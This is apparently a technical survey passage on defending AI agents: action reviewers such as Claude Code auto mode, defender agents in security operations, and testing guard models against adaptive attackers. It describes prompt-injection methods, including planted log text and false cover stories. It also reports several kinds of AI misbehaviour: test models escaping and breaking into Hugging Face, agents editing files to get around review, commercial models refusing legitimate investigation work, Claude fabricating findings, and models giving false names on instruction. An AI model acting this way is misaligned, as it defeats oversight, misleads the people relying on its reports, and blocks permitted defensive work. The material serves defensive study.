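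The current rules are stricter. The user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers a single action unless the user makes it a standing one. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, are now hard denials, which no approval can override. The reviewer also enforces prohibitions such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a prohibition can be lost when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule wherever the user needs a guarantee.

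A test of this skill has to separate permission from danger. The benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this by changing only the evidence of permission while keeping the request, the policy and the action's effect fixed. Each scenario has four versions, and the action is permitted in some and forbidden in others. A reviewer that reacts only to danger will give the same verdict on all four, so it will get some of them wrong.

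### The August tests

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer is at least as safe as a typical user who clicks through permission requests.

In the most direct comparison, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

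The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to reverse the result. The two kinds of review also complement each other poorly. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the model's mistakes and the testers' mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect the testers to have refused about 16. The commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a tired user is a weak second check after the model. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the reviewer beats constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation.

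Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, possibly according to the task, and because the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

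Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week adversarial test. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the work included inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

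The 7% figure makes the results look somewhat better than they are because it includes the attacks Anthropic had already seen. The result on the unseen set is more informative because it suggests the changes did more than fix particular examples. The changes also gave the reviewer useful context without making it read the agent's justifications or a hostile page. For example, the software can check directly whether a repository is public.

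For the last test, on prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against agents that read planted instructions. The attacks had been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result shows little about the reviewer because attacks on Anthropic's latest models almost never succeeded even with auto mode off. The average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test was more informative for OpenAI's competing agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own action reviewer on, so that reviewer and the restrictions that came with it stopped roughly 70% of the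 attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the current rates may differ.

A zero on a fixed set of attacks shows that those attacks rarely or never work on those versions of the product. But ten runs of the same scenario resemble one another, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all similar ones, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of them. It also doesn't rule out an attack that someone designs against the current system. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed a working attack on auto mode less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result.

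### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on a much harder kind of task. They wrote 128 prompts about running and maintaining software in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as which items the agent should delete. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers determined whether the user had authorised each one. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

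Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When an agent couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, it often got the same effect by editing the files where that tool keeps its records. In the clean-up tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so its verdicts were about as informative as chance. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the test took place in April, before Anthropic's work with Apollo, so the 81% miss rate should not be taken as the rate for dangerous actions in ordinary use of auto mode. But the test supports Anthropic's own finding that consent is the weak point. The gap in coverage also remains, since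 most edits inside the working folder are still exempt from review, according to the current documentation.

According to Apollo Research, any reviewer that can block an agent's actions faces a dilemma about when to step in. If it steps in when the agent writes a risky change, it will interrupt a lot of work that would never have caused harm. If it waits until the agent runs or publishes the change, it has fewer chances to catch it.

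OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, uses a different boundary, which is the sandbox that Codex runs in. The sandbox limits which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the internet. Auto-review is a separate Codex agent that judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. In 4 of those 7 cases, the agent found a safer way to continue.

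The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping. It caught 99.3% of injected attacks in three categories, including stealing secrets, but 90.2% when the team included other categories such as deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the extra misses were not serious. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. If the reviewer misses a problem inside the sandbox, the sandbox still limits how far the damage can spread, but it doesn't protect the project's own files because the agent needs to be able to edit them.

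### How much a reviewer leaves open

Most tests count attacks that succeed, which makes a reviewer look good when the agent ignores the attack and never proposes the harmful action. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested the reviewer's decisions directly. They took 97 harmless tasks in banking, office work, travel and messaging from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. For each task they generated tool calls that it did not need, then checked whether a defence would allow them. Each unneeded call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is

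$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of the unneeded calls allowed}}{\text{total weight of the unneeded calls offered}}$$

Suppose the task is to update a rent payment, and the two unneeded calls are checking the account balance and transferring money to a stranger. A defence that allows only the balance check scores 1/28, or about 0.04, while one that allows only the transfer scores 27/28, or about 0.96.

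Auto mode scored 0.30, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for four research defences. A simple list that allows every tool the task needs, with any recipient or amount, would score 0.36. Auto mode also allowed every harmful call needed for 74 of 581 attacks (13%), compared with 3% to 8% for the research defences. Those attacks would succeed only if the agent attempted the harmful calls.

Auto mode also interfered little with legitimate work. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 92.4% to 89.0% with it on, while one of the stricter defences, using the same model to make its decisions, reduced completion by 35 percentage points. Leakage can be low without reducing completion, however. Another defence, Progent, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task and narrows it as the task proceeds, scored 0.10 without completing any fewer tasks.

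The ranking has several limitations. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest came from rules that the researchers wrote. Auto mode was designed to stop serious harm in coding sessions, not to enforce minimum permissions for a bank transfer. The researchers also had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and auto mode received each call without the steps that would normally come before it. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt, auto mode allowed every call. A reviewer that takes permission from the user's messages depends on other software to identify correctly which text is the user's.

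### Chrome's narrower reviewer

Google applied isolation more strictly to its Chrome agent, which constantly reads pages written by strangers. One Gemini model plans the agent's next step, and a second, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether that step serves the user's goal. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, never the unfiltered content of a page. If the critic rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

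The reviewer in Claude Code reads the whole command, which may be long and may contain text that a hijacked agent copied from a hostile source. A reviewer that sees only a short description of a click gives an attacker much less room for persuasion, but it also misses facts that may decide whether the click is safe, such as what the page says will happen next. Isolating the reviewer from the page also doesn't prevent mistakes that the models make on their own. The browsing agent and its reviewer are both Gemini models, so they may misread a user's goal in the same way even if only the agent has seen the hostile page.

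Google therefore limits where the agent can go. For each task, a component that doesn't read untrusted pages decides which websites are relevant. The design, called Agent Origin Sets, has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Even a fully hijacked agent could then send data only to sites on the second list. Parker says Chrome started with a simpler version that tracks only the second list. When the model writes a web address, a fixed check allows only known public addresses, because an address can itself leak private data.

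Chrome asks the user to confirm the most consequential steps, such as visiting a banking site, signing in with a saved password or completing a purchase. These steps are rare, so confirming them should tire users less than approving every command. A separate classifier checks each page for injected instructions while the planner works. Google's description gives no miss rate for the critic or the whole system, so its protection can't be compared with auto mode's.

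### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Both companies decide what to withhold from the reviewer, but sometimes neither the conversation nor the command shows whether an action is safe. For example, a user may ask the agent to rebuild a program from scratch, which usually involves a standard command that deletes the old build. That command may delete only files the computer can regenerate, or it may delete the source code if the project contains a faulty or malicious script. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart.

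*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before the reviewer decides whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, cuts off the network and runs the command while recording what happens. It then gives the reviewer a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

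To test this, the researchers made 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They then varied what one reviewer model could read.

| What the reviewer reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
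| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the report, more context reduced harm mainly by making the reviewer more suspicious of everything. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm further but did not reduce false alarms. Only the observed effects let the reviewer tell the dangerous tasks from their twins. Adding the full conversation to the observed effects seems to have made the reviewer slightly worse, which fits Anthropic's experience that extra text can mislead a reviewer. However, the difference is only about seven tasks, and the researchers ran each task once.

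They also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in reviewer. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks. In both arrangements the agent was a GLM model and the reviewer an OpenAI model, so these figures compare two designs and don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The hidden-damage tasks also suit Caper unusually well, because they put the harm where a reviewer of text can't see it. The smaller improvement on SABER is probably closer to what a builder could expect.

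Running the command first added little time. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the sandbox added 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The method works only for effects the system can undo. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a sent message, so it has to block network access during the trial run. A malicious tool could also do nothing harmful during the trial and cause damage later.

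The report also brings back part of the original problem, because an attacker may have written the changed file lines it includes. Wu and colleagues tell the reviewer to treat everything in the report as evidence and never as instructions, but they have not tested this against an attacker who knows how Caper works.

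## Using a defender agent to investigate and respond

An action reviewer can stop a harmful action before it runs. But if the office-move assistant has already sent private mail to a stranger, someone has to find out what happened, stop further leaks and repair the damage. A defender agent can do much of this work.

When a defender agent is detecting attacks, a wrong judgement leaves an attack running or wastes an analyst's time, but when it responds by changing the system, a wrong change can do as much harm as the attack. Most measurements of this work come from security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's logs for all kinds of intrusions, but an agent that guards an AI assistant must follow the same steps.

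### Noticing an attack

Language models are too slow and expensive to read everything a company logs, so cheaper software has to detect attacks first. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the systems of a large technology company and hid 26 types of attack among ordinary activity. The simulation produced about 422,500 events a day. Simple detectors turned these into 4,732 signals, and a program that combined related signals reduced them to 85 alerts. Only the alerts reached the language model, which spent one to six seconds on each.

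For the office-move assistant, such a detector might flag any message to an address the user has never written to. Nobody needs to approve an alert, because it changes nothing. The serious mistake is missing an attack, since the later steps begin only when there is an alert. Canale's recommended system found 88% of attacks of the types that had shaped its rules but only 17% of attacks of other types, and a better language model at the end of the process would not have found the attacks it missed.

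### Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

Models investigate much better when they can run searches. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes a Norwegian experiment in which four models received an alert and a summary of the network logs, and recognised none of the malicious cases. When the same models could choose database queries, read the results and ask for more, they recognised 93% on average. The test covered only one attack scenario. GPT-5-mini, which did best, also called every harmless case uncertain, so a person would have had to check them all.

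Agents can also review far more evidence than people can. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, Hugging Face's analysis agents reconstructed more than 17,000 of the models' actions in hours.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate an attack with commercial models, but they refused. Business Standard's *Decoded* explains that their safeguards could not distinguish a team investigating an attack from someone planning one, so the company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. The coding platform OpenCode met similar refusals in the middle of an attack, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 requests from a competition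 in which students defended live systems. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about malware, but none of those about log analysis. A builder should find out before an incident whether the investigating model will read malicious code, because a refusal can halt the investigation even if the attacker's files don't deceive the model.

An agent that can search may still reach the wrong verdict. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, of which 225 came from the attack. Each of the five common agent designs they tried missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it shows only that one search found nothing. Asking an agent to review its verdict in the same conversation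 made the results worse, and one such method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong.

The team's system, AIDA, makes the investigating agent commit to a verdict. A second agent challenges the verdict in a separate conversation, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. AIDA used the same underlying model as the other methods but missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, so the improvement came from how the team organised the work. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that flagged only attacks in the sample. A program that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% and raised no false alarms. The comparison between AIDA and the other methods is therefore more informative than the 3.1% figure.

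A defender agent can also reach the correct verdict but give an incomplete account of the attack. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eleven models on average collected enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's recoverable actions, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. Anyone who plans a clean-up from such a report will probably leave part of the intrusion in place.

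A model's power to close alerts most needs a limit, because a closed alert may get no further attention. In Canale's tests, models that were free to close alerts removed about 90% of the false alarms. Depending on the model, they also lost 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, because they closed every alert for those attacks. To limit these losses, Canale set a fixed policy that sends the highest-risk alerts straight to an analyst and lets the model close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, the detectors found 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it lost four attacks.

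A person is a weaker check if the model's verdict arrives with the alert. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who saw a model's "safe" verdict missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without a hint. It would make sense to show analysts the evidence before the model's verdict.

### Containing the attack and recovering from it

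In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four models in charge of responding to 40 simulated incidents each, in which an attacker went from sending a phishing email to stealing data. The models could isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account.

| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containments after checking trusted evidence about the target |
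|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often took action against innocent targets too. Sonnet 4.5 acted less often, which is the main reason it looks the most careful. It got at least one containment wrong in 72% of the incidents where it contained anything, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek. These models are no longer current, and their instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged them to use the tools.

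Mistaken containment can take a working server offline, so an attacker who can provoke it may not need to break in. But waiting lets the attacker continue. A sensible compromise is to let the agent take narrow, reversible steps by itself, such as quarantining one email or blocking the assistant from sending messages for an hour. That gives a person time to decide whether to isolate a server or reset accounts.

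Recovery is usually less urgent once the attack is contained. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment, recovery and the prevention of repeat incidents into an agent's own loop, and warns that badly configured rules can protect too little or restrict too much. Recovery can destroy evidence or bring the attack back. For example, if the defender agent restores the assistant's notes from a copy made after a planted email corrupted them, it restores the false memory too. The agent can list what to delete and restore, but a person should approve the list.

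### Evidence that the attacker wrote

A defender agent has to read the attacker's emails, files and requests, and any of these can contain text meant for the agent. The attacker can reach the agent without anyone opening a message, because a request to a public server leaves text in the server's log. This is how intruders reached the log-reading agent that stopped recording their activity.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured the effect on GPT-4o mini, a small older model, using 120 malicious log entries for each condition. Directly ordering the model to disregard its instructions never made it label an attack harmless. False claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time, but 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the structure of the log led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96%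 of summaries, and in 38% even when the output had to fit a fixed template. The model rarely labeled these attacks harmless, so a monitor that checked only the labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Canale tested newer models against an attacker that saw each verdict and revised its text. The attacker got Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close 22% of the attacks on the first try and 56% within eight tries, excluding attacks the model would have closed anyway. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded with 17% on the first try, and three more tries didn't raise that rate. The successful texts offered an innocent explanation, such as an authorised repair, rather than giving orders. Instructing the model to treat evidence as data doesn't stop this, because a false explanation is also data. Real attackers seldom see the verdict, so the 56% is closer to a worst case.

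The fixed policy helped here too. When Canale's attacker targeted seven attacks in the complete system, Gemini 4 closed two of the targeted alerts, but both of those attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. This is a small sample, but the protection came from evidence the attacker didn't control and didn't depend on the model recognising a lie.

An agent with tools can also act on what it has read. In 15% to 25% of Barnes's incidents, depending on the model, the agent used a name or other detail from planted text tailored to the incident. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted system measurements led operations agents to compromise their own clusters. A filter that took account of the data's structure blocked those attacks without harming normal performance. A builder can also separate reading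 from acting. The agent that reads raw logs has only search tools, and other software checks its requests against a short list of permitted responses.

### Revising the defence after an attack

The last step is to change the defence so that the same attack fails next time. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, April 2025) does this by rewriting instructions, without retraining any model. An orchestrator decides whether a request concerns forbidden material. If the request seems safe, a responder answers it, and an evaluator checks the request and answer together. If the evaluator flags a problem, the orchestrator reassesses the request and can pass it to a deflector, which refuses.

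An optimiser improves the orchestrator and evaluator separately. It tests each on labelled requests with different instructions and worked examples, and keeps the version whose decisions score best. For jailbreaks, Cai and colleagues used 20 requests for training and 80 for validation. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark where lower scores are better, the system cut Llama 3 8B's score from 0.078 to 0.038. It refused 7.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 7.1% for the unprotected model. Llama Guard 3 achieved almost the same StrongREJECT score but refused 13.9% of those harmless requests.

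The team also tested how quickly the system adapts. After the optimiser had seen five examples of each of 5 strong attacks, the system refused 60.7% of requests across 15 attacks, including those 5. After the optimiser had seen examples of all 15, the system refused 73.0%. The first result is more encouraging because 10 of the attacks were new to the optimiser. However, the team used a fixed set of attacks, none of them written against the optimised system. The agents can also all run on one underlying model with different instructions. If they do, a flaw in that model could affect the orchestrator, responder and evaluator together.

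Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, present HARD, which revises the defences of an agent with tools. It can edit a written security policy that the agent reads and a rule that checks the agent's actions. The process repeats four steps:

1. HARD runs the agent against a batch of attacks and keeps the records of failures, which include unfinished tasks as well as successful attacks.
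2. A model reads each record and decides whether the policy or the rule needs to change.
3. A model rewrites that part, aiming for the smallest change that fixes the failures.
4. The revised agent faces another batch.

In the main experiments, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the failures of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and rewrote the agent's defences. The team then tested the rewritten defences on attacks not used in the revision.

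| Attack | Success with no added defence | Success against the best handwritten defence | Success against HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1% |
| Instructions planted in content the agent reads | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Corrupted memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Corrupted add-on skill | 60.5% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| Harmful request revised after each attempt | 36.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
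| Harmful request spread over several turns | 30.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |

These figures come from the main results table. The paper's text gives slightly different ones for HARD, such as 15.4% instead of 12.1% in the first row. Either way, HARD stopped roughly four-fifths of the fixed harmful requests that would otherwise have worked, but only about a quarter of those that an attacker kept revising. HARD also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed when planted instructions were present, from 24.2% to 17.8%.

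The results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the share of tasks the agent completed under memory attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks, so testing on those alone would have missed the problem. A person should therefore approve each revision after tests on unseen attacks, ordinary tasks and tasks under attack, and should keep the previous version. These precautions matter even more if the revisions draw on real incidents, because attackers would then write part of the material used to revise the defence.

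Retraining a defender on past cases can also go wrong if the rewards are badly set. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts, with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it earns $(1-p)-p$ on average and sending it earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore pays whenever

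$$1-2p > 0.5p, \qquad \text{that is, } p < 0.4.$$

The reward favours closing an alert even when the chance of an attack is 39%. Before this training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. Afterwards, it closed 43% to 86%, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

### Identifying the attacker's model

A defender sees only the requests and commands that reach its systems, but these can reveal which model is behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer attacking agents something valuable, such as access keys. To get it, an agent must name its model in what looks like a routine connection step, then write a few work notes. The system accepts the name if the agent gives a plausible one. Otherwise, it compares short letter sequences in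 the notes with samples from known models and picks the closest match.

The method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. The names alone were enough in 88% to 90% of runs, and the writing alone in 36% to 54%, compared with 7% for guessing. An ordinary prompt injection that asked for the model's name never got a true answer in 30 runs, and every agent recognised it as an injection.

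Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a false name. The models complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Identification from writing was still 77% accurate. When the system ignored names of models for which it had no writing samples, overall accuracy recovered to 79%, but all the false names in the test belonged to such models. An attacker who used the name of one of the 15 models for which the system had samples would have passed this check.

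Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. It observes how the harness hides secrets from the model, how long the harness waits for a slow command and whether it sends several requests at once. The decoy picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that defenders could use this information to track models and harnesses across attacks, and to test defences against the software that attackers actually use. If the attacker and the defender agent use the same model, the attacker can practise on a close copy of the defender. That is a good reason to have a model from another family re-examine the alerts that the defender agent closed, though it doesn't prove that the attacker has found a shared weakness. If a company hosts the attacker's model, the defender can also ask it to find and close the attacker's account.

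### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic discovered one attack that was using a model it hosted. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

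The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. A guard model that judges one exchange at a time would have little reason to flag such a task. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025, but doesn't say which system flagged it or how long the campaign had been running.

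Over ten days, while still investigating, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Banning an account cut off the attackers' access to Claude but could not remove them from a victim's network or recover stolen data.

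Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case, so both sides used the same company's models. The report gives no measure of how accurate that analysis was. According to the report, Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check Claude's results, and investigators who rely on it have the same reason to do so.

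A second concern is the attackers' cover story, which had already persuaded Claude once and resembles the innocent explanations that misled the models in Canale's tests. Anthropic's investigators knew the accounts were hostile when they gave Claude the records. A defender agent that reads the same story while deciding whether to close an alert wouldn't have that information.

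## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

The attackers in Anthropic's espionage case had a cover story that worked on Claude, but if it had failed, they could have written another. Many tests of defences don't account for this because they use a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested PIGuard, a guard model that looks for prompt injections, in front of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard fixed attack never succeeded, but an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 71% of the test scenarios.

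A builder who wants to know how a defence will hold up can test it in this order:

1. State what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets and how many tries are allowed.
2. Run known attacks.
3. Run attacks that the defence's developers can't have seen, and put familiar cases in unfamiliar contexts.
4. Revise attacks against this particular defence.
5. Measure how much harmless work the defence blocks at the same settings.
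6. Find out whether the defence or the protected model stopped each attack.

### Stating what the attacker can do

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can calculate how each change to the input would affect the result. Attackers with black-box access can only send inputs, and some see the model's scores while others see only its final output. Anyone can download PIGuard or Llama Guard, so a company that uses such a guard unmodified should assume that attackers have white-box access to it, even if they have only black-box access to the model it protects.

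The builder of the office-move assistant might assume that the attacker can email the user and has bought a subscription to the same assistant to practise on. The attacker would see whether a private message arrived, but not what the guard decided or what the user had asked for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections against a given agent, assumes a very similar attacker, who observes only successes and doesn't know which defence is in place. By contrast, the automated search that beat PIGuard received the guard's verdict and confidence score after each try.

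The number of tries matters just as much. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 99% chance within 500. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore compares attack techniques using the same number of queries for each.

### Known attacks

Known attacks are easy to run, and a defence that fails against them needs no further testing. Rerunning them can also show whether retraining has broken something that used to work. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, but builders can learn more from a fixed list of attacks by changing how they count the results and adding harmless cases.

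Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models and two versions of a general-purpose Mistral model prompted to act as a guard. They placed 100 harmful requests inside 84 jailbreak templates collected from the internet. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts, but it missed every request in at least one template, so an attacker who tried all the templates would always have succeeded. Eight other models also missed every request at least once.

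MD-Judge, another guard, missed almost nothing in this test, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests that Bassani and Sanchez put into the same templates. It may have been reacting to the templates rather than the requests, although some templates contain enough objectionable text to justify a flag.

### Attacks the developers have not seen

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

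Young reports that every guard did worse on the new prompts. This is partly because the two sets contained different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score much better on the public set. According to the paper's counts, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its decline is real. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught a little over a fifth of the harmful public prompts and about the same share of the harmful new ones.

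IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B declined least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. That recommendation looks doubtful. Granite Guardian flagged about 50% of all the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so it seems to have given no usable verdict on most of the rest.

Some guards answered requests instead of classifying them. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. The answers included complete disinformation articles. Young found these cases with software that flagged long, conversational replies, and checked a sample by hand. Young thinks this probably happens because developers built these guards from general-purpose assistants, whose original behaviour can resurface. A guard can thus inherit a weakness from its base model. The surrounding software should treat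 anything other than a valid verdict as a block and should never pass the guard's own text to the user.

Young wrote the new prompts for the study, partly in styles expected to succeed, and some of the labels are debatable. One of the paper's examples is a general question about what protects an organisation against social engineering, which many companies would want their assistant to answer. The most difficult category, requests framed as corporate business, had only 28 prompts.

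The study also can't show why Qwen3Guard did so much worse. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts (contamination), or the new prompts may have been harder. Bassani and Sanchez came closer to separating these explanations by rewording DeepInception, a published jailbreak based on fiction, while keeping its logic. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every request in the original version, harmful or harmless, but missed between 55% and 98% of the harmful requests in the reworded one, depending on the fictional setting. The guard had probably learned to recognise the published wording, although the new version could also be a better attack.

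A builder can repeat this test with any known attack. The reworded versions should stay out of the training data, and the builder needs new ones whenever the results have influenced the guard's design.

### Harmless changes of context

A guard can also change its verdict when nobody is attacking it. Many assistants look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt before the model answers. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether such documents affect guards. They used three Llama Guard models and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard classified 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The researchers then calculated

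$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the verdict changed}}{\text{all cases}}$$

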